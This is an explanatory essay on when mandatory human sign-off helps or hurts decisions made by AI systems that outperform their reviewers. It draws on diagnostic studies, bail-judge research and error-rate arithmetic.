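# Costs of mandatory human review once AI systems outperform their reviewers

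## What mandatory review is, and what it means for AI to outperform its reviewers

Mandatory review is a rule that a person, the reviewer, must approve each output of an AI system before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist signs a scan report that a program drafted, a caseworker confirms a decision on benefits, and a programmer approves code that an AI agent wrote. The reviewer can accept the output, reject it, or override it by replacing it with a different one. Some laws require this step, and many organisations impose it on themselves because they expect a person to notice the machine's mistakes.

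The reasoning holds up well while the AI system is clearly less accurate than its reviewer. Once the system is more accurate, review may add errors as well as remove them, and it takes up busy people's time. Review may still be worthwhile, since a reviewer can catch rare failures in a system that does well on average, and someone remains accountable for the decision. To weigh these drawbacks and benefits, we need to know exactly what reviewers are required to do and what "more accurate" means.

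Psychologists were arguing over a version of this problem seventy years ago. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of using facts about a person to predict an outcome, such as whether a prisoner on parole would offend again. One was an experienced professional's judgment, and the other was a fixed formula that a clerk could apply. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 usable studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Many of the studies were near-ties. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of them, and human judges did in 6% to 16%.

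Meehl also supplied the classic argument for letting a person overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should overrule the equation. It is hard to tell a decisive fact like this from a hunch, and mandatory review leaves that judgment to the reviewer in every case.

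### Four arrangements, one patient

People use "human in the loop" for several arrangements that treat the same case differently. In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with upper back pain. An AI system processes the nurse's note and the patient's vital signs, and ranks her as non-urgent with a probable muscle strain. She actually has a tear in the wall of her aorta, which can kill within hours.

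Under mandatory review, the ranking has no effect until a doctor approves it. The doctor may spot the danger and override the ranking before it does harm. But every other patient's ranking also waits for the same doctor, including the ones the AI system got right.

Selective review means sending only some cases to a person, chosen by a rule such as low AI confidence. If the department set the confidence threshold at 90% and the system's confidence was 96%, the woman's ranking takes effect at once without a doctor seeing it. A rule that sent every patient over 50 with back pain to a doctor would have included her, so her safety depends on how the rule is written.

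Checks after the fact are usually sampled audits. The hospital draws two of every hundred rankings from the past month, and a doctor compares each with the patient's full record. The woman's case has a 2% chance of being drawn. Even then, the finding would come too late to help her, but the hospital could use it to make changes for later patients.

The last arrangement is supervision with power to stop the system. The supervisor tracks the whole system's results over time, which is called outcome monitoring, and does not see individual rankings. She might count how many patients ranked as non-urgent end up in intensive care within a day. The patient with the torn aorta adds one to that count. If the count passes a set limit, she switches the system off and the nurses go back to ranking patients themselves.

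A hospital can run several of these at once. Only mandatory review guarantees that a person has had the chance to change each patient's result before it takes effect, though it doesn't guarantee that the person will use that chance well.

### Three meanings of "outperform"

In the plainest sense, an AI system outperforms its reviewers if it is more accurate on average. Its error rate, *e*, is the share of cases in which its output is wrong before review, and this must be lower than the reviewers' own error rate on the same cases. Outperforming can also mean making fewer serious errors, or producing better results for patients, defendants or claimants once the system is used in a working institution.

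An AI system can be more accurate than its reviewers on average and still make more serious errors. Suppose a thousand patients arrive, 50 of whom have a condition that could kill them that day. Doctors working alone rank 850 of the thousand correctly and miss 3 of the dangerous cases, while the AI system ranks 900 correctly and misses 8. The doctors therefore make 147 minor errors and 3 grave ones, and the system makes 92 minor errors and 8 grave ones. The doctors do better overall if one grave error is worse than 11 minor ones. A missed aortic tear probably is worse than 11 needless scans, but that is a judgement about harm, which accuracy figures don't include.

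Results in practice can differ from both. A correct diagnosis changes nothing if it arrives after the doctor has acted, or if the treatment would have been the same anyway. Sometimes the right diagnosis also leaves the treatment decision open. In an essay republished by NDTV, Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy, cannot bear to wait, and chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which is the more immediate threat, and his doctor recommends monitoring. A test that scores only the diagnosis would give full marks for both patients without assessing either treatment decision.

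### The Boston emergency study

Much of the recent argument about AI and doctors depends on *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. Its main subject is OpenAI's o1 series of language models, which date from late 2024. Most of its experiments used written teaching cases, but one used the cases of 76 real patients admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

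An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the method. The journal version dropped the word "superhuman". The researchers drew cases at random from two weeks of admissions to general medicine or medical intensive care. Two internists, doctors of general adult medicine, read each full record, including follow-up visits, and decided on the final diagnosis. This was the reference label, the answer treated as correct when a decision is scored. Two other internists and the AI models then received the text available at three points in the patient's stay, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The first two internists graded the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. The blinding worked, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists when asked to guess their source, and the other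 did so for 94%.

A list counted as a success if it held the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 patients, while the two physicians succeeded with 42 and 38. By admission, the model's lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages.

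So o1 beat two doctors on average accuracy at a narrow task, but the evidence that it is better at avoiding serious errors is weaker. In a separate experiment with 20 teaching cases, graders gave a version of o1 a perfect score for its written reasoning on 78 of 80 responses, and attending physicians a perfect score on 28 of 80. Using the same set of cases, the researchers also measured the share of dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses that each list of possible diagnoses included at the triage stage. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the physicians'. With only 18 usable cases, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

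The choice of comparison doctors drew the sharpest criticism. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in her newsletter, youcanknowthings, Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, pointed out that no emergency physician took part. Internists rarely work at triage, and she noted that the model's advantage disappeared at admission, a stage internists know well. That pattern fits her explanation, but it would also appear if the model and the doctors simply converged as more information came in. Only a test with emergency physicians would distinguish the two explanations. Her more fundamental objection was to the scoring. An emergency doctor listing five possible diagnoses will put rare, deadly conditions ahead of common, harmless ones, and a scoring rule based on the final diagnosis penalises that. She would have counted missed deadly conditions instead.

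The experiment also used only text. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, says that a doctor in the room can examine the patient and hear hesitation in a voice. The internists in the experiment could do neither. A real reviewer often could, so the experiment may understate how well reviewers would do. That is uncertain, though, because the human judges in Grove's meta-analysis did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. Nurses and doctors had also questioned the patients, examined them and written up what mattered, so the 67% is the model's accuracy when a skilled human team prepares its input.

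The sample of two doctors and 76 patients was small, but the result still matters because it came from real patients with untidy records. Earlier claims of this kind rested mostly on polished case reports. Rodman said the study validates diagnostic performance but does not show that deploying the model improves care. He had in mind using the model for a second opinion that warns when a doctor may be going wrong, which would reverse mandatory review by having the machine check the person.

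### From a test set to a working service

Newer evidence shows larger gaps. In October 2026 Microsoft presented results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated roles debate a case, ask for more information and order tests. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from medical publications, against 36% for doctors who could consult reference material. On 325 emergency records the figures were 80% and 47%. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the doctors were generalists and that the system also chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

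This partly answers one complaint about the Boston study, since the system had to request information step by step instead of receiving a finished file. But the emergency set contains only hospitalised patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and it leaves out anyone who went straight to intensive care. The exchanges were simulated, and when a record held no answer to a question, the program supplying the information could make one up. Clinicians also corrected 13 of the 71 reference labels they rechecked, so a doctor who named the true disease in one of those 13 cases could have been marked wrong, while a system that gave the mistaken diagnosis was marked right.

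The choice of cases matters most for anyone deciding about review. Journals publish cases because they are hard and strange, and most of the cases a clinic sees are neither. Suppose the AI system is right on 83% of hard cases and the doctors on 36%, as in the benchmark, while on routine cases the doctors are right 97% of the time and the system 95% (both routine figures are invented). If hard cases make up a tenth of the work, the system is more accurate overall, by about 94% to 91%. If they make up one case in fifty, the doctors are more accurate by about a percentage point. The two are equally accurate when hard cases make up about 4% of the work. A system that leads by 47 points on the benchmark can therefore be less accurate than the doctors in the clinic. To know whether it is, the clinic needs its own mix of cases and both error rates on the routine ones, and the benchmark provides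 neither.

Some researchers have tested AI in conditions closer to ordinary clinical work. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used patient records, including scans and laboratory results, from a public hospital in a low- or middle-income country, and included the diagnoses recorded on the wards as a comparison. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested eight physicians and several AI systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on primary care cases in which they had to choose what to ask the patient. Its 150 Polish-language cases were synthetic, however, and the paper calls for trials in routine clinics that measure patient outcomes.

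### How far the premise reaches

"The AI outperforms its reviewers" is therefore a claim about a given task, population and period, and it may not hold for a different task or population. Rodman conceded in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done less impressively with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a rival British system, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that success on Boston cases reveals little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield added that the study gave no breakdown of where the model failed. If its errors cluster among elderly patients or people who speak little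 English, a hospital that serves many of them has a different *e* from the published one.

Even when nobody changes anything on purpose, the cases an AI system handles can become different from those on which it was built and tested. New diseases appear, a clinic's patients grow older, and staff start to write their notes differently. This is called distribution shift. Developers also replace their models, usually with better ones, but a new model does not necessarily do better on every task. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between o1-preview and the older GPT-4 on six long-established diagnostic cases.

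The premise that AI outperforms its reviewers is secure for some tasks. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, recalled in TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* that as a student he counted blood cells by eye, which took half an hour or more per sample and often went wrong. A machine now does the count more accurately than he could. But a cell count has a right answer that anyone can check, and the job is the same in every hospital. Diagnosis varies by specialty and patient, and David Liebovitz of Northwestern Medicine told the same outlet that there is no agreed standard for measuring the reasoning behind it. A hospital therefore has to compare its AI system with its own reviewers again, on its own cases, whenever it gives the system a new task, opens a clinic for a new group of patients or installs a new model.

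## How a less accurate reviewer can improve or worsen decisions

When doctors check an AI system's work, they leave most outputs alone and change a few, so the result depends on which ones they change. A hospital therefore cannot predict the effect of review just by comparing the system's error rate with its doctors' error rate.

### The error rate after review

When a decision has two possible answers, such as whether to admit a patient or send him home, the effect of review depends on the AI error rate, *e*, and two rates that describe the reviewer. The catch rate, *s*, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false reversal rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones.

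After review, some of the AI system's mistakes remain because the reviewer missed them, and some new mistakes exist because she changed a correct answer:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *s*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

Without review the error rate is *e*, so review lowers it only if

*s* × *e* > *f*(1 − *e*)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which she creates one. With only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so the condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right.

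*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) applies the same accounting to AI models that correct other AI models. The change in accuracy equals the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of correct answers made wrong, divided by the number of cases. The paper's mathematics questions have many possible answers, so an override can also replace one wrong answer with another without changing accuracy. To improve accuracy, corrections must still outnumber new errors, but they need not make up half of all overrides.

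Now suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 cases, with *s* at 50% and *f* at 2%.

| | AI wrong in 4% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 400 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 200 | 50 |
| Correct answers she makes wrong | 192 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 392 | 248 |
| Overrides that are right | 200 of 392 (51%) | 50 of 248 (20%) |

Review removes eight errors with the weaker system but more than doubles the number of errors with the better one. The reviewer is the same in both columns, but the better AI leaves her fewer mistakes to find and slightly more correct answers that she could wrongly change. Her corrections and her mistakes cancel out when *e* equals *f*/(*s* + *f*), which here is about 3.8%.

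Telling her to look harder for mistakes would not solve the problem. If she caught all 100 of the better system's errors but still spoiled 2% of its correct answers, there would be 198 errors. With *s* at 50%, she would have to cut *f* to about 0.5%, or one correct answer in 200, to avoid adding more errors than she removed. The example also favors the reviewer by keeping *s* fixed. Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that people inspect less carefully as mistakes become rare.

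A hospital could easily miss the damage done by review. If its doctors made errors in 10% of cases before it adopted the AI system, an error rate of 2.5% after review looks like a success, and the hospital may credit the doctors' checking, even though the system alone would have made errors in 1% of cases.

### Unequal harms and the cost of checking

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad and the reviewer's time as free. To include both, let *H* be the average harm that she prevents by correcting an AI error, *h* the average harm from an error that she introduces, and *c* the cost of reviewing one case, all in the same units. Review is then worthwhile if

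*s* × *e* × *H* − *f*(1 − *e*) × *h* > *c*

Review can reduce errors and still take too much time to be worthwhile. In the 4% column, the reviewer prevents a net eight errors. If each check takes three minutes, she spends 500 hours on the 10,000 cases, or more than 60 hours for each error prevented.

Unequal harms can also justify review that increases errors. Suppose the cases in the 1% column are scans, the 50 errors the reviewer corrects are missed tumours, and the 198 she introduces are needless repeat scans of healthy people. If a missed tumour is 20 times as bad as a needless scan, she prevents harm equal to that of 1,000 needless scans and causes 198. Errors rise from 100 to 248, but patients are much better off overall. If a needless scan costs $200, counting the patient's time and worry, review is worthwhile as long as each check costs less than about $16.

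That result depends on the kind of mistake she makes. If she dismissed a tumour that the system had found in 43 or more of her 198 false reversals, review would do more harm than good. A hospital therefore needs separate values of *f* for the system's positive and negative findings, since the overall value could be the same whether review helps or harms.

Doctors already accept many small errors to avoid a few grave ones. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. They compared the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple formula that gives points for nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. A patient counted as needing admission if he required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went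 home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients met that definition. The published rates work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 patients:

| Who decides | Accuracy | Wrongly sent home | Needlessly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 55% | 4 | 441 |
| Score: admit above 1 | 60% | 8 | 389 |
| Score: admit above 7 | 79% | 113 | 93 |

The rule that admits only patients scoring above 7 is clearly more accurate than the doctors. But it sends home 109 more patients who needed care, while making 348 fewer needless admissions. The doctors do better if one wrong discharge is worse than about three needless admissions, and most people would probably say that it is. The case for the doctors is weaker against the threshold of 1, which clinical guidelines recommend. Compared with that rule, the doctors make roughly a dozen more needless admissions for each wrong discharge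 they prevent, although this figure is imprecise because the published rates are rounded.

### Knowing something the AI lacks

If a reviewer replaced every AI output with her own answer, the error rate after review would be her own. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can improve on it only by leaving most outputs alone and intervening where she is more likely than the system to be right. Her accuracy when working alone is weak evidence of whether she can do that.

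A less accurate reviewer can most clearly improve a decision when she knows an important fact that the model lacks. In Meehl's example, an equation predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening, and someone overrules it because she knows he has broken his leg. She may be worse than the equation at predicting ordinary evenings, but she can verify the broken leg, and it nearly settles the question.

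To see why the second half of that skill matters, suppose an equation is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 evenings, and 100 of those errors are caused by an injury that a human observer knows about. If she overrides the equation only on those 100 evenings, errors fall to 900. If she also overrides it on 500 hunches, of which 150 are right, she corrects 250 of its errors instead of 100, and her catch rate rises from 10% to 25%. But she also spoils 350 correct predictions, which brings the total to 1,100 errors, more than the equation makes alone. Her knowledge of injuries was equally good in both cases, and the extra errors came from treating weak evidence as if it were a broken leg.

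In medicine, a doctor can have information that the AI system lacks. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include them. As Alur and colleagues point out, the medication may also be missing from the electronic record of a patient who has had little contact with the health system. A doctor can ask the patient about it. The doctor loses this advantage once the AI system has the same information, for example if a nurse writes "takes warfarin" in the notes and the system reads them, as the language models in the Boston study did.

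A reviewer has to make an effort to find information that could improve a decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a person who chooses how much effort to spend learning about the available options. She gains more from that effort when she has the final say than when the AI does, so she investigates more. This is an argument for giving reviewers real authority, since a doctor whose objections rarely change anything has little reason to ask the patient more questions. But in the model, her effort falls as the AI becomes more capable, whoever has the final say.

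### How shared errors lower the catch rate

Even a good reviewer cannot use her own judgment to correct an error that she would have made herself. Suppose she is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 cases when she works alone, and the AI system is wrong on 400. If their mistakes are unrelated, she would have the right answer in about 360 of the 400 cases the system gets wrong. If both struggle with the same blurred scans and unusual patients, they might be wrong together on 300 cases, leaving 100 errors that she could correct. She is 90% accurate on her own in both scenarios, but the largest share of the system's errors that she could correct falls from 90% to 25%.

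Ma and Zhang's experiment shows something similar with AI models in the reviewer's place. They gave three models 150 competition mathematics questions, took each model's most frequent answer over 16 attempts, then tried several ways to correct it. When a model reasoned through a question eight more times, the new attempts rarely agreed on a different answer often enough to justify an override. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When an override required at least six of eight programs to agree on a new answer, this method corrected 2.59 answers per 100 cases and made no correct answer wrong. That fits the idea that a check helps more when it relies on a different method, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of running the code.

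The same experiment tested helpers that were less accurate than the model they corrected. With looser agreement rules, these helpers spoiled more answers than they fixed, and with stricter rules they fixed slightly more than they spoiled. None of the changes in accuracy was clearly different from zero. The stricter rules prevented harm mainly because the helpers rarely intervened, and under the strictest rule they did so on only two distinct questions. The experiment used models answering mathematics questions, so the numbers do not carry over to doctors or judges, but a hospital that told its reviewers to intervene only when certain could expect the same trade-off, with reviewers doing less harm but rarely intervening.

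People can also come to share the AI system's errors because they have seen its answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers on 122 items where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model had got right. On the items it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Seeing the model's answers led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not, on the items where human input would have been most useful.

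Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, told Wharton Human AI Research that when radiologists and an AI system examine the same image, the radiologists tend to forget how much of their evidence overlaps with the system's. Suppose a faint shadow raises a radiologist's estimate of disease from 50% to 70%, and the system also reports 70%. If their evidence is independent, she should now be about 84% sure. If the system relied on the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 70%. If she treats the system's report as confirmation anyway, she becomes more confident in the errors they share. Moehring's research suggests that a slightly weaker AI system can sometimes help a person more, if it uses information the person lacks.

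The order in which people and machines give their answers also affects *f*. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people AI advice with having a person and the AI judge separately and an independent second person settle any disagreement. When the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with it in 71% of disagreements, while people who received its answer as advice accepted it in only 34%. The tiebreakers were no better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers. Their advantage came from making fewer false reversals, but the arrangement required a second person's time.

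### Testing whether experts add information

How accurate experts are on their own doesn't show whether they know something useful, so Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan, Devavrat Shah and several colleagues developed direct tests. The first, ExpertTest, comes from the study of emergency bleeding. It pairs patients who are as similar as possible on the nine facts in the score. Any formula that uses only those facts must treat patients who match on them the same way. If the doctors also know nothing beyond those facts, swapping their decisions for the two patients should not make them worse on average.

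The researchers randomly swapped the decisions within each pair, repeated this to make 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, and counted how often a shuffled version had as few errors as the real one. Most swaps didn't change the number of errors, because the doctors had usually made the same decision for both patients or the patients had the same outcome. In a run with 1,000 identical pairs, only 44 swaps did. The doctors had matched the decisions to the right patients in 42 of those pairs and to the wrong patients in 2. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

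So doctors who were less accurate than the score still had information that no formula could extract from the score's nine inputs. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) also found that the doctors' decisions helped to predict outcomes among patients with the same score, including patients with scores just above and below 2. Admission might itself lead to urgent treatment, which would make the doctors look better informed than they were. This problem is reduced, but not removed, because a specialist usually made the later treatment decision at these hospitals and the researchers counted readmissions among patients sent home.

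Exact pairs are rare when the input is an image, so *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) groups cases whose outcomes a whole set of algorithms can barely tell apart. Within such a group, each algorithm's predictions have almost no covariance with the true outcomes. If an expert's answers do vary with the outcomes inside the group, she is adding information that the algorithms lack.

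They applied this test to 500 chest X-rays, eight algorithms and three radiologists, looking for partly or fully collapsed lungs. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms performed about equally well. But for 148 patients, nearly 30%, every algorithm gave a positive answer, while the radiologists could partly tell who had the condition. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they were using information in the images that the algorithms missed. The reference label was the majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favoured the three radiologists being tested if radiologists share habits of interpretation.

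Yet giving these radiologists the final say would have helped very little. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not, so the algorithms, which classified every patient as having it, made 42 errors. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 healthy patients but wrongly cleared 17 sick ones, which would have left 41 errors. The second would have raised the total to 51, and the third would have left 41. The radiologists score better in the paper because it uses a measure of correlation, on which an algorithm that gives everyone the same answer gets zero.

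Their judgment was still useful. When the first radiologist read an X-ray in this group as clear, the chance that the patient had a collapsed lung fell from 72% to 49%. That is a good reason to order another test, but the risk is still too high to send the patient home. Alur and colleagues propose a formula that uses the expert's answer as an input and sets its weight in each group from past cases. They prove that, apart from a small approximation error, this gives a lower squared error than any algorithm in the set whenever the expert's answers vary with the outcomes. Mandatory review instead gives the reviewer's "no" full weight in every group, even where it is right only half the time.

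## What experiments and field data show about human sign-off

When an AI system is better than people at a task, adding a person makes the results worse on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, so the researchers could look for complementarity, where the combination does better than either alone.

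Vaccaro and her co-authors found that people and AI together outperformed the better of the two mainly when people alone did better than the AI. In those experiments, the combination performed about 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. When the AI alone did better, the combination performed about 0.54 standard deviations below the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that someone who is good at a task is also good at judging when to trust the AI.

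Comparing the pairs with the better of two measured scores makes them look slightly worse than they are, because the higher score is more likely to have been lucky. That bias would affect both groups of experiments, so it can't explain why the pairs gained in one and lost in the other. A bigger limitation is that many of the experiments used short tasks with little at stake. People who make such decisions for a living might do better, because they are experienced and often have information about the case that the machine lacks.

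### Sixty-two bail judges

Bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic city have the final say on whether a defendant goes free before trial. An algorithm recommends release or detention by adding up points for facts such as age and prior arrests. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these cases, which 62 judges handled between 2016 and 2020. The final outcome went against the algorithm in 18% of cases. Of the defendants it would have released, 12% stayed in jail, and of those it would have jailed, 54% went free.

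A strict judge may override the algorithm because they want to release fewer defendants, even if they agree with how it ranks them by risk. To remove this difference, the researchers held each judge's release rate fixed. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers compared misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime) among those 80 with the misconduct they would expect among the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the records of judges who released nearly everyone.

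Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides of a city's release algorithm raised misconduct among released defendants by about 2.4 percentage points, to 15.9%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate. A rougher estimate, with a standard error of 14 points, is that 69% did worse than if they had picked defendants to release at random. When the researchers compared judges with a machine-learning model instead of the city's simple points system, the share who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

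Every judge in the study saw the algorithm's recommendation, so the study could not measure how accurate they would have been without it. They may have been even worse. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Their work was therefore much like office sign-off, where a reviewer has a file, a recommendation and little time. Judges who questioned defendants properly might do better.

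### What the better judges did differently

Ten percent of the judges beat the algorithm, and it's hard to identify them from a résumé. They had about as many years of experience as the other judges and similar politics, were no more likely to have a law degree, and overrode the algorithm about as often. Police work was the only background that predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the judges who beat the algorithm.

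The two groups also used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those inputs alone, and the two sets of predicted decisions led to almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they must have been using something useful that the model didn't have. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, and would have improved by applying their own habits consistently and ignoring everything else in the report.

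The weaker judges misread some of the information in front of them. They were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicts misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

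The better judges' success may also reflect the release conditions they set. They ordered drug or alcohol conditions 9 percentage points more often than the weaker judges and supervision 13 points more often, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of the better judges' success came from the conditions they chose after deciding to release defendants. That would still be a good reason to keep these judges involved, but it wouldn't mean they judged risk better than the algorithm.

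Stopping the weaker judges' overrides would bring the city nearly all the benefit, and letting the better judges keep theirs would add little, according to a rough estimate from the published averages. Relative to the algorithm, the weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points and the better group lowered it by 1.5, so an overall increase of 2.4 points implies that the better group handled about a fifth of the cases. (This group is somewhat larger than the top 10%, because the researchers sorted judges by how likely they were to beat the algorithm.) Ending all overrides would lower misconduct by 2.4 points, compared with about 2.7 if the better group kept theirs.

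Finding the better judges would also be difficult. A judge's record in the first half of the period helped predict their record in the second half, so the differences in skill are real. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers considered most estimates of individual performance too imprecise to be reliable.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs but let managers hire against its advice. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left the job sooner. No group of firms hired by test score alone, so the study can't show how accurate the test would be without managers. Length of stay is also only part of what makes a good employee. A manager who chose a more talented applicant over one likely to stay longer would appear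 to have made a worse hire.

### A trial that favored the judge

Judges did better in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). A judge there decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to go free or can just sign a bond. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment estimates risk from the person's age and criminal history, and a second formula turns that estimate into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose which of 1,891 cases would come with the recommendation, and the judge made the final decision in all of them.

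Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% of cases to 75%, but didn't make the decisions more accurate. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly because it would have required cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source language model, which made the same kind of mistake and was also less accurate than the judge.

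The two research teams asked different questions, which is why this result seems to contradict the bail study. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, without its advice, demanded it in 25%. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so a strict formula is unlikely to do well on that outcome.

Suppose 5 of 100 defendants would commit a violent crime if released. A formula that requires cash from 36 people, including all 5, makes 31 errors. A judge who requires cash from 25 people and misses all 5 makes 30. The judge makes fewer errors only by requiring cash from fewer people. Angelova and her colleagues removed this effect of strictness by comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, but the Dane County comparison did not. The county's result is therefore good evidence against adopting that formula at that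 strictness. It is much weaker evidence that the judge was better at telling defendants apart, since a more lenient cutoff might have reversed the result.

The result also depends on how bad it is to demand cash needlessly. For violent crime, the data favored the judge if a needless demand was at least about a third as bad as a missed crime. For missed court dates, the data favored the judge if a needless demand was at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed appearance. Below those levels the results were ambiguous, and no weighting the researchers tried clearly favored the formula. They used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases and present the results as an illustration of their method.

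Judges also have reasons to follow a recommendation besides its accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation partly shields a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before an election, with little change in misconduct. If a judge follows a recommendation because it's safer for her career, her approval adds little evidence that the decision was right.

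### Reviewers who know nothing extra

Judges sometimes know things the algorithm doesn't. Laboratory experiments can remove that advantage and show what people do with a recommendation when they have little to add. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers made the advice from the two almost identical. Both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

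The students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to hand over the decision completely, and 7 points more often when they could adjust its answer. A right to override can therefore make people more willing to use a machine, which matters where staff would otherwise refuse. But the students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the loss was too small to distinguish from chance when the advice came from the model alone.

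The pattern of adjustments is more worrying than the average loss. Sele and Chugunova found that the students were less likely to change a recommendation when it was badly wrong than when it was slightly wrong, and that the changes they did make to badly wrong ones were smaller. A reviewer who adjusts good recommendations and leaves very bad ones alone makes ordinary decisions worse and misses the serious errors that mandatory review is supposed to catch. However, the students had no training in the task and little at stake, and the matched human advice was as accurate as the model's, so the experiment does not directly test a machine that clearly outperforms people.

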